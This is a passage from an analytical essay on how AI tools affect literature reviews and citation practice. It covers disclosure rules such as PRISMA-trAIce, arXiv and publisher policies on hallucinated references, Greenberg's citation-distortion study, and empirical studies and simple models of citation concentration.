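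These authors may use AI if they can show that it does not weaken the review's methods. They must report the tool's name, version and date of use, the stages it affected, the evidence that it suits the task, its limitations, and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they should publish the prompts and outputs. In a talk on choosing a tool, Flemyng listed five things to examine: its purpose, where its training and testing data came from, its validation, its usability, and its transparency and licences.

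Authors who use AI in a review should make and report that decision when they write the protocol, and the position statement includes a template sentence for this. The timing matters because an author who tries three tools and then reports only the one whose papers fit the expected answer can still write an accurate methods section.

Authors have to declare AI that "makes or suggests judgements". The examples range from deciding whether a study is eligible to extracting data and drafting the conclusions, but they don't include searching. A deep research agent that picks 20 papers out of 300 surely suggests a judgement about eligibility, so a careful author would declare it. But an author who had a chatbot write the Boolean query could reasonably conclude that they needn't declare it, even though a missing synonym in that query can exclude more papers than bad screening.

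Flemyng and colleagues name no penalty for authors who fail to declare. An editor can presumably refuse the manuscript, but only after noticing.

### The PRISMA family

PRISMA 2020 is the usual checklist for reporting a systematic review, and authors must follow it when a journal requires it. Flemyng and colleagues point out that it has items on automation tools. According to the UBC Wiki, librarians and methodologists added PRISMA-S in 2021 to improve the reporting of searches. PRISMA-S came out the year before ChatGPT and was designed for searches that a reader could repeat.

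Despite its name, PRISMA-AI mainly covers reviews of research about AI in medicine, not the use of AI tools to conduct reviews. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, 2025) proposes PRISMA-trAIce to fill that gap. Holst gives the number of items as 14, but the article's table lists 17. Reviewers who follow it report each stage at which they used AI (the listed stages include searching), the full prompts, and the settings that affect the output. They also report what proportion of the output people checked and how they settled disagreements with the tool. The flow diagram shows papers excluded by AI separately from those excluded by people.

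These items would tell a reader far more than most reviews do now, but they require authors to describe the format of the tool's output, not to publish the output itself. A reader would learn that the AI rejected 230 records but not which ones. Authors also don't have to report which included papers only the tool found.

PRISMA-trAIce also has no official standing. In *PRISMA-trAIce* (Moher, 2026), five members of the executive group that oversees PRISMA declined to endorse the checklist. They objected that Holst and colleagues had explained little about how they chose the items, had skipped the consensus process for new extensions, and might confuse authors by using the PRISMA name. Holst had argued that a process lasting several years could produce a guideline that was obsolete on publication. That is a good reason to publish a checklist quickly, but a weak reason to put PRISMA's name on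 it. In August 2026 the executive group was preparing its own guidance on AI tools and expected to publish it soon. Until then, reporting the PRISMA-trAIce items is voluntary.

### Publishers' policies

Naddaf and Quill report that most publishers require authors to disclose their use of AI but differ on which uses count. An author who used a chatbot to find papers may therefore have to declare it at one journal but not at another. These publishers also require people to oversee the tools.

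The penalties that publishers described to Naddaf and Quill are for non-existent references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript, or let the authors revise it if the findings still hold and there is no sign of broader misconduct. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor problems. Springer Nature withdraws the submission, but it will correct a published paper if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable.

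Individual editors can be stricter than their publisher. Alison Johnston co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, a Taylor & Francis journal, and bars authors from resubmitting a paper in which she finds such a reference. None of these publishers described a penalty for choosing papers badly.

### arXiv's rules

Since 31 October 2025, authors can post a review article or position paper in arXiv's computer science category only after a journal or conference has accepted it following peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Moderators used to accept such papers at their discretion. arXiv's reason, quoted by HKUST Library, was that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

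arXiv published no figures to support this, so Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, measured AI-generated text in both kinds of paper. It was more common in reviews. But reviews are a small part of arXiv, and the estimated number of AI-generated papers was almost six times as high among the rest. Suppose a category receives 100 reviews, 30% of them generated, and 1,200 other papers, 15% of them generated. The rule would hold back 30 generated reviews and 70 written by people, and let through 180 generated papers. In the Computers and Society category, the rule could cut the number of papers by half.

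The rule does nothing about how authors find papers. It leaves that to the journal or conference, whose peer reviewers may not ask.

A second rule applies to all authors. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and leftover remarks by the model, such as an offer to change a summary. CERN Courier (2026) adds a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to Analytics Insight, moderators flag the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. The Decoder reports that after the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only after a peer-reviewed venue has.

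In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. arXiv's submission figures support that doubt. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about 1,350 a day and nearly twice as many as two years earlier. In October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice for authors who use AI.

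Even perfect enforcement would catch only careless authors. An author who lets a tool choose every source but deletes the references that don't exist would avoid the ban. arXiv also requires authors to report significant use of generative AI, in line with the standards of their subject, but few subjects have a standard for reporting how authors found the literature for an ordinary introduction.

### Testing Lin's claim

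In a September 2025 article, Lin claimed that academics had studied the use of AI in writing but not in choosing literature. Lin argued that fabrications can be corrected and that bias in the real information chatbots present is the more insidious problem. The rules can be sorted by which of these two problems they address.

| Rule | Does it cover finding papers? | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Position statement on RAISE | From eligibility onwards; does not name searching | None |
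| PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S | Yes, for systematic reviews | Left to journals |
| PRISMA-trAIce | Yes, for systematic reviews | None, voluntary |
| Publishers' AI policies | Depends on the publisher | Revision, rejection or correction, for non-existent references |
| arXiv's rule on reviews | No | arXiv won't consider the paper |
| arXiv's ban | Only where the search leaves visible errors | One year, then peer review first |

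The claim was already too strong for systematic reviews when Lin made it, because PRISMA-S was four years old and the RAISE team was working on version 2.1 of its recommendations that month. It still largely holds for narrative reviews and the introductions to research papers, where most citing takes place. People writing these can follow every rule in the table without saying how they found their sources.

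The penalties closely match Lin's distinction. The specific ones all punish errors visible in the finished text, such as invented references, which are easy to prove. To prove that an author overlooked a paper because of a chatbot, an editor would need to know what the chatbot returned. A rule requiring authors to keep the list of results would let editors check the selection, and following it would take little effort, since most tools can export the list.

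### What authors disclose and what journals catch

Little is known about how many authors follow the disclosure rules. Jay, Morgan and colleagues published a protocol in 2026 for a study of the quality of AI-assisted systematic reviews, but it contains no results. Journals often don't ask authors about AI use, as the Oxford University Press survey showed.

A journal could estimate compliance by comparing an anonymous survey of its review authors with the disclosures in its published reviews. If 30% of the authors say they searched with AI, but only 3% of the reviews disclose it, then at most one in ten AI users is disclosing. Software that detects AI-written text can't replace the survey because it examines only wording. It would not flag a review whose author wrote every sentence but let a chatbot pick the papers.

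There is more evidence on screening for bad references, most of it from Naddaf and Quill:

- Johnston rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that match published bibliographies oddly or only in part, then checks those by hand.
- Frontiers, a Swiss publisher, flags potential reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. Its tool also looks for irrelevant and retracted works, and some flags turn out to be false alarms.
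- GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It flagged 9,000 for manual checks, or about 1.3%, in around 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference but would not say how many there were.

These figures can't be ranked. Johnston's counts papers rejected after a manual check, while the other two count suspected cases. Hers also comes from one month at one journal, and with 100 submissions the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%. It does show, though, that an editor who checks can find problems.

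Far less happens after publication. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They had acted on about 45. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and publishers can't act on errors they haven't noticed, so the figure reflects a lack of checking more than a refusal to correct. The audit team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen the papers they have already published.

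### Questions for judging a finished review

An editor, peer reviewer or reader can ask the following questions in order. The first three need only the review and its attachments, and the rest take some outside knowledge or work.

1. Do the references exist, and do they still stand? Software can do most of this. One non-existent reference may be an accident in formatting. Several suggest that nobody opened the sources, in which case the remaining questions are hardly worth the time.
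2. Does the author explain how they found the papers? A statement that AI "improved the language" leaves the search unexplained. Silence doesn't show that the author worked without AI, so an editor should ask directly whether a tool found, ranked or rejected any papers.
3. Where did the included papers come from? If a single tool supplied all of them, its index and ranking set the limits of the review. If most also turned up in a separate database search, the tool's preferences matter less.
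4. What happened to papers that the reader already knows? A peer reviewer can write down five to ten relevant papers before looking at the reference list, including some that are rarely cited. A paper missing from the list may appear among the exclusions, with a reason that the peer reviewer can accept or dispute. If it appears in neither place, the search failed to find it, and the author should search again.
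5. Who rejected the other papers, and did anyone check? The editor can ask for 60 random records from those that the tool rejected. If none of them is eligible, the tool has probably lost no more than 5% of what it rejected, which could still be many papers if it rejected thousands.
6. How do the included papers differ from the other eligible ones? The comparison can cover age, citation counts, countries and methods. If the review has 30 papers from North America and the eligible papers that it left out are mostly from Africa and Asia, the author needs to explain why.
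7. What is the strongest evidence against the conclusion? The reader looks for it in the review, then reads the cited passage. A review that mentions no opposing study on a disputed question probably comes from a one-sided search, or from a summary that dropped the criticism.

For a short narrative review, the second, fourth and seventh questions will usually be enough. A review that will guide treatment needs all seven, and the editor should see the list of excluded papers before sending the review to peer reviewers.

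Honest answers can still leave serious faults hidden. The record for the imaginary school garden review lists 350 records but omits any study that neither search returned. The authors can't report a change that the provider made to the tool without telling them. If a library database reorders its results with a language model, they may not even know that they used AI. A log entry can show that C. D. compared 60 claims with their sources, but not whether C. D. read carefully or clicked through them in ten minutes.

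The author may also have chosen the review question after talking to a chatbot, long before the record begins. If the chatbot described school gardens as a nutrition programme, the author may never have thought to ask whether they improve children's science marks, and every criterion and search would follow from the narrower question.

Nor can anyone find an omission that many reviews share by examining one of them, however complete its record.

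## Measuring the effect on a whole field

Finding an omission that many papers share requires comparing them. A neurologist in Boston did this for one medical claim 13 years before ChatGPT was released, and his results show how far selective citation can go without AI.

### Selective citation before AI

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and recorded the 675 citations they made about it.

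He then compared ten papers that reported their own data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six contradicted or weakened it. In three of those six, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

The ten papers received 214 citations, and 94% of them went to the four supportive papers, or about 50 for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the difference. The laboratory's researchers never cited one of their own critical papers, though they made 104 citations to other data on the subject.

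Review articles caused much of the distortion. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. If 20 papers cite a review and the review cites four data papers, those 24 citations create 80 paths from the later papers to the data. In his network, 63% of all paths ran through a single review, and 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold. The growth in paths exaggerates how quickly belief spread, because paths multiply when they pass through a review. But it does show how many later papers depended on what a few reviewers chose to cite.

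Greenberg also simulated a fairer literature, in which every paper supporting the claim cited the critical evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities in the network.

He studied only one claim, so we can't estimate from his results how often this happens, but they show that all four premises of the argument from selection can hold when people do the selecting. An AI tool could make such a case worse or better. A tool that ranks by citation count would list the four supportive papers first, while one that looked for every paper with patient data might find all ten.

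### The dispute over online search

Researchers had a similar argument when journals moved online. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, combined data on 34 million articles and their citations with records of when journals went online. As more issues came online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. He suggested that online search and hyperlinks take researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion, which may speed up consensus and narrow the range of findings they build on.

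Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, replied that citations had become less concentrated. Using citations to more than 27 million papers, they calculated the percentage of papers needed to account for 80% of the citations. A higher percentage means citations are more evenly spread.

| Field | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% |
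| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |

The share of papers that received at least one citation within two years also rose, to 80% in medicine by 2005. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which Evans had used, fell. Only the humanities showed no such trend.

Larivière and colleagues concluded that Evans had found either a marginal effect or an artefact. This conclusion is too strong because, as they acknowledge, their analysis did not include online availability. Suppose that growth in the literature and longer reference lists lower the top tenth's share of citations by five percentage points over a decade, while online search raises it by two. The share then falls by three points overall, even though online search concentrates citations. Larivière and colleagues measured this kind of overall change, which does not isolate the effect of online search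 that Evans was trying to estimate.

The same problem affects research on AI. Citations could have spread out after 2022 even if AI tools slowed the spread, and they could have narrowed for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How the choice of measure can reverse the answer

Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) showed in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat uncited papers. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all. Using reference lists, they found that concentration rose by 4% to 7% between 1980 and 2020 when they left out uncited papers, but fell by 5% to 8% when they included them.

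Suppose a field has ten papers, five with four citations each and five with none. Three of the uncited papers then receive one citation each, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the ten papers | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Gini, all papers | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gini, cited papers only | 0 | 0.24 |

Three previously uncited papers have now been cited, which most people would call broadening. But inequality among cited papers alone has risen, because the newly cited papers have fewer citations than the rest.

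A study of AI that uses only reference lists could wrongly show that a tool made citations more unequal. This could happen if the tool helps authors find obscure papers and each of those papers gets a single citation. To find out whether researchers are forgetting papers in their field, a study has to start from a list of everything published, including the papers that nobody cites.

### How a small lead can grow

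The earlier example of two equally good papers with 60 and 40 citations compared authors who choose in proportion to citations with a tool that shows only the leading paper. A simple model also covers weaker and intermediate feedback from existing citations to new ones. If the papers have *a* and *b* citations, the chance that the next citation goes to the first paper is:

chance = *a*ᵏ / (*a*ᵏ + *b*ᵏ)

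Here *k* is the strength of the feedback. With 60 and 40 citations, it has these effects:

| *k* | Chance that the leading paper gets the next citation | Its share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Falls |
| 0.5 | 55% | Falls |
| 1 | 60% | Stays at 60% on average |
| 2 | 69% | Rises |

When *k* is 2, each paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the square of its current count, so the paper with 60 citations has a chance of 3,600 / (3,600 + 1,600), or 69%. After 100 more citations, the papers would have about 129 and 71, and the leading paper would get 77% of the next 100. If the chances are recalculated after every 100 citations, 500 new citations bring the totals to about 466 and 134, compared with 360 and 240 when *k* is 1. The second paper therefore ends up with little more than half the citations it would have had with *k* = 1, although it is just as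 good as the first.

A paper's new citations could grow with the square of its existing count if the tool and the authors both favor highly cited papers. Suppose the tool shows papers in proportion to their citations, and authors choose from the list in the same way. A paper with twice as many citations as another is then twice as likely to appear and, if it appears, twice as likely to be chosen, so it gets four times as many new citations.

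In a real field, only some authors would search this way. If three in ten follow the squared counts and the rest follow the plain counts, the leading paper gets about 63% of new citations instead of 60%. Among 100 new citations, chance often moves the number by five in either direction. Distinguishing 63% from 60% with reasonable confidence would take more than a thousand citations, so feedback could run for years before anyone could see it in a pair of papers.

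In the model, a tool that searches by meaning could also help. If authors currently behave as though *k* were 1.5 and the tool lowers it to 1, the most cited papers stop pulling further ahead. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) describes simulations in which language models acted as authors and chose their references from recommended papers. When the recommendations were random, the most cited papers gathered fewer citations, so the recommendations affected what was cited, at least among simulated authors.

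### What researchers have observed

Four large studies look for such effects in real papers:

- Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*, examined what people read on arXiv and what the authors of preprints cited.
- Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, compared papers by the same authors in the same fields over time.
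- Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, looked at a single field, health informatics.
- Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in *Nature*, covered six natural sciences over 45 years.

They disagree partly because they count different things as AI use.

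| Study | What counts as AI use | Data | Result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues, readers | Reaching arXiv through Bing after it added a chatbot | 246 million views and downloads | Newer and less-cited papers, more books |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, authors | Signs of AI writing in an abstract | 2.1 million preprints, 2018 to June 2024 | Younger references, more books |
| Yan and Ni | Share of AI-like text in the paper | About 2 million articles, 2021 to 2024 | References spread over more fields, but the link weakened after 2022 |
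| Feng and colleagues | Signs of AI writing in an abstract | 69,209 articles | More references, on more varied topics |
| Hao and colleagues | AI as a research method, judged from title and abstract | 41.3 million papers, 1980 to 2025 | Fewer topics, more unequal citations |

### Readers who came from Bing

The reading data are the closest any of these studies comes to observing AI search. Bing added a chatbot based on GPT-4 in February 2023, and Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google, before and after the launch. For example, if the typical paper opened through Google became 0.10 years younger over the period and the typical paper opened through Bing became 0.28 years younger, the estimated effect of the launch would be the difference, 0.18 years. The change among Google visitors is subtracted because a similar change would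 probably have happened among Bing visitors without the chatbot.

The measured effect was about two months. Bing visitors also opened books at a 26% higher rate and opened papers with fewer citations. These results count against the idea that AI search sends everyone to the classics. However, the records show only that a visitor came from Bing, so they include people who clicked on an ordinary search result. The effect on chatbot users could therefore be larger than the average.

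### Authors who wrote with AI

In the second part of their study, Kusumegi and colleagues identified each author's first preprint with an abstract that showed signs of AI writing. They compared the author's references before and after that point with those of authors whose abstracts showed no such signs. Authors who showed signs of AI writing became 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the change was not significant on SSRN, the social science archive. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% fewer citations on average.

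The last figure is weak evidence that these authors prefer obscure work, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations, and authors who cite newer papers will usually cite less-cited ones too. Still, if AI had pushed these authors strongly towards famous papers, the figure should have risen.

Yan and Ni measured how widely each paper's references were spread over 26 fields, using entropy:

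*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of references in each field. A paper whose references all come from one field scores 0, and one that draws equally on four fields scores log 4, or about 1.39. In 2021, papers with more AI-like text had more widely spread references, with an estimated link of 1.277. By 2024, the link had fallen to 0.455 but was still positive. So although the paper's abstract mentions "relatively narrower knowledge inputs", papers with more AI-like text still drew on somewhat more fields than the same authors' other papers.

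The 2021 figure is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and Yan and Ni explain that the measure then mostly picked up standardised writing and earlier language software. If people who wrote in this polished style before 2023 tended to do interdisciplinary work, the style would no longer distinguish them once everyone could produce such text with a chatbot. The link would then weaken even if nobody changed how they chose references. Comparing papers by the same author reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an author may write differently for different kinds of paper.

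Yan and Ni also found that, from 2023, later authors were more likely to cite a paper with AI-like text without also citing its sources. Researchers who study citations call this disruption and usually take it as a sign that a paper has displaced earlier work. But the same pattern would appear if later authors relied on the paper's account of the literature and never opened its sources, and the disruption index doesn't show which happened.

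Feng and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers had longer reference lists that covered more varied topics. But the papers themselves each covered fewer topics, and their abstracts were closer to the typical language of those topics. Feng and colleagues point out that a longer and more varied list can include papers that have little to do with the argument. Nobody checked whether the additional references were relevant.

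The AI-assisted papers also more often had a first author outside the English-speaking countries. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that in 2025 AI helped write 28% of biomedical papers from the UK and 85% of those from South Korea. Researchers in different countries may cite differently for reasons unrelated to AI, so a difference in citations between the two groups may partly reflect country rather than AI use.

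Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that the share of biomedical papers with signs of AI writing rose from 19% in 2023 to 89% in December 2025. The few authors who still write without AI may be unusual in other ways, which makes them a poor control group.

### AI as a research method

Hao and colleagues have the best-known evidence of narrowing, but it mostly concerns uses of AI other than literature review. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods in these papers included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which classify data and images. The group would therefore include a biologist who uses a neural network to count cells, but not one whose only use of AI is asking a chatbot for relevant papers.

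The researchers turned each paper into an embedding and measured the range of topics that a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Citations were distributed more unequally among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers. The Gini coefficient describes the citations that AI papers received, so it provides little evidence about how their authors chose references.

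Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data explained much of the concentration. Training a neural network takes many examples, so researchers who use one tend to work where large datasets exist. This reason to expect narrower research topics doesn't apply to literature searches, because researchers can search for papers even in a field with little data.

AI methods can also widen research. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold provided missing data, and researchers moved towards less-studied proteins. The effect of an AI method therefore seems to depend on what limited the research before, and neither result can be carried over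 to AI search.

### Changes in whole literatures

Another approach is to ignore who used AI and see whether long-running trends changed after 2022. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends continued. The average number of references kept rising in all five disciplines studied, though the rise appeared to level off in computer science and physics and to speed up in the health and life sciences. The paper suggests that biomedical researchers had begun to use AI for literature reviews, but it has no data on who did so, and it did not measure whether researchers were citing the same papers.

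Standard statements in papers can make a field's topics look as if they are narrowing. Bekkerman and colleagues found that biomedical papers seemed to become more alike in topic after 2022, but many of the words responsible came from statements about licences, data and authors' contributions, which more journals had begun to require. Most of the apparent decline in diversity disappeared after they removed 105 such terms.

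Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, removed such passages before comparing papers and still found growing similarity. They compared more than 26,000 papers with samples of 3,000 papers from the five preceding years. The share of text that closely resembled a recent paper averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. Only about 5% of the matching pairs were linked by a citation. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of matching pairs grew from 290 to 1,310, but the number linked by a citation grew only from 27 to 36.

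Some of these authors may have missed closely related work, which a better literature search would have found. Others may just have used the same conventional phrases. Language models can't have started the trend, because it began in 2021, before ChatGPT. They may have added to it since, as Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest.

Two other sources link AI to similar writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the computer science abstracts most like another abstract had a larger share of AI-modified sentences than the rest (23.0% compared with 18.7%). *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) cites three studies from 2024 in which AI assistance made different users' texts and ideas more alike. Papers with similar prose can still have different references, so none of this shows that authors have begun to cite the same papers.

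### Why these results can differ from laboratory tests

In laboratory tests, models favour famous papers and, as Alemohammad and colleagues found, papers that other models chose. Studies of published papers mostly find reference lists that are longer, more recent or more varied. However, Zhao and colleagues found that in papers containing invented references, the real references lean towards prominent authors. Both sets of results could be correct, for several reasons.

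**Authors filter what a tool suggests.** Suppose a tool suggests ten papers, eight famous and two obscure. An author who already knows the eight would have cited them anyway, so the tool adds only the two obscure papers to the list. Although the tool mostly suggests famous work, it makes this author's references less famous on average. A newcomer who knows none of the ten might cite all of them, with the opposite result. The average for a field would then depend on both what the tool suggests and how many of the field's authors are newcomers.

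Most of the studies detect AI from writing style, which doesn't show whether an author also searched with it. This makes a real effect look much smaller. Suppose an author with 40 references would normally take eight of them, or 20%, from the most cited tenth of the field's papers. If five of the 40 instead come from an AI tool that picks such papers 30% of the time, the expected number rises from 8 to 8.5. Now suppose half of the people who write with AI also search with it, as do a quarter of those who don't write with it. The average difference between the two groups is then only a quarter of the 0.5 increase, or about 0.13 references per list.

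**Much of the data is old.** Yan and Ni's articles end in 2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues' preprints end in June of that year, before deep research tools, as they note. An author who asked a chatbot for help in 2023 had to find most of the papers elsewhere, whereas a deep research agent has much more influence over the reference list. Studies of the earlier period could therefore miss an effect that exists now, and laboratory tests of older models may not describe current tools either.

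**One author's reference list can broaden while different authors' lists grow more alike.** Suppose four researchers from different specialties write about the same disease. At first, each cites eight papers from their own specialty. Then they all ask the same AI tool, and each cites the same 12 papers it recommends, three from each specialty.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| References per list | 8 | 12 |
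| Specialties per list | 1 | 4 |
| Papers that any two lists share | 0 | 12 |
| Different papers cited by the four authors | 32 | 12 |

Each list is now longer and more varied, as Feng and colleagues found for AI-assisted papers. If the 12 papers are recent and not very well known, the lists would also match Kusumegi and colleagues' results. But the group has stopped citing at least 20 papers, and a study that examines one list at a time would miss that loss.

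### Measuring whether authors cite the same papers

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to measure how much reference lists overlap among authors writing on the same question, before and after those authors start searching with AI.

The expected overlap follows from how often each paper is cited. If a share *r* of the lists cites a certain paper, the chance that two lists chosen independently both cite it is *r*². Adding this up over all papers gives the average number that two lists share:

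average shared papers = Σ *r*² = (references per list)² × HHI

HHI is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of all the citations in the lists, and the second form assumes that the lists are equally long. Alemohammad and colleagues prove a similar relation for their experiment. The relation means that concentration across a field and overlap between its authors' lists measure the same thing, if the authors choose from the same papers.

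A raw count of shared references would mislead, because it rises as reference lists get longer. Suppose authors each cite 40 papers, chosen at random from 4,000. By the same formula, two lists share 40²/4,000 = 0.4 papers on average. If the lists grow to 50 papers, the average rises 56% to 0.625, although nobody's preferences have changed. Reference lists have been growing for years, so researchers need to compare the overlap with what lists of the same length would share by chance.

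The comparison also needs the following:

- **Records of searching.** Authors would report which tools they used to find papers, or share their search histories. Signs of AI in the text are not enough.
- **The same authors over time.** Comparing an author's earlier and later lists avoids treating a difference between countries or levels of experience as an effect of AI. A group that has not yet adopted AI search would show what changed for other reasons.
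- **A full candidate pool.** The pool should include papers that nobody cited, since these are the ones a field may be forgetting. It should also be the same size in each period, because a growing literature reduces overlap by itself.

An experiment would show more clearly whether AI search causes reviews to cite the same papers. Suppose 40 researchers agree to write a short review of the same question, each with 30 references. A random half may search with AI and edit the tool's suggestions as they normally would. Each group of 20 provides 190 pairs of reference lists to compare. If two lists share an average of nine papers in the AI group and six in the other, AI search has made the lists more alike, even if each list in the AI group covers more topics. The pairs are not independent, because every list appears in 19 of them, so the organizers would need to repeat the experiment with other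 questions before relying on the result. They could also let some participants use a different company's tool, to see whether the overlap extends beyond a single product.

Greater overlap can be good. If every author in Greenberg's network had cited all ten papers with original data, their reference lists would have overlapped more, and the claim about β amyloid would have looked much weaker. Researchers would also need to count how many of the studies against a conclusion appear in each list. If a tool raises both the overlap and this count, it has helped authors find evidence they used to miss. If the overlap rises while the opposing studies disappear, the tool has led authors to leave out contrary evidence, as happened with β amyloid.
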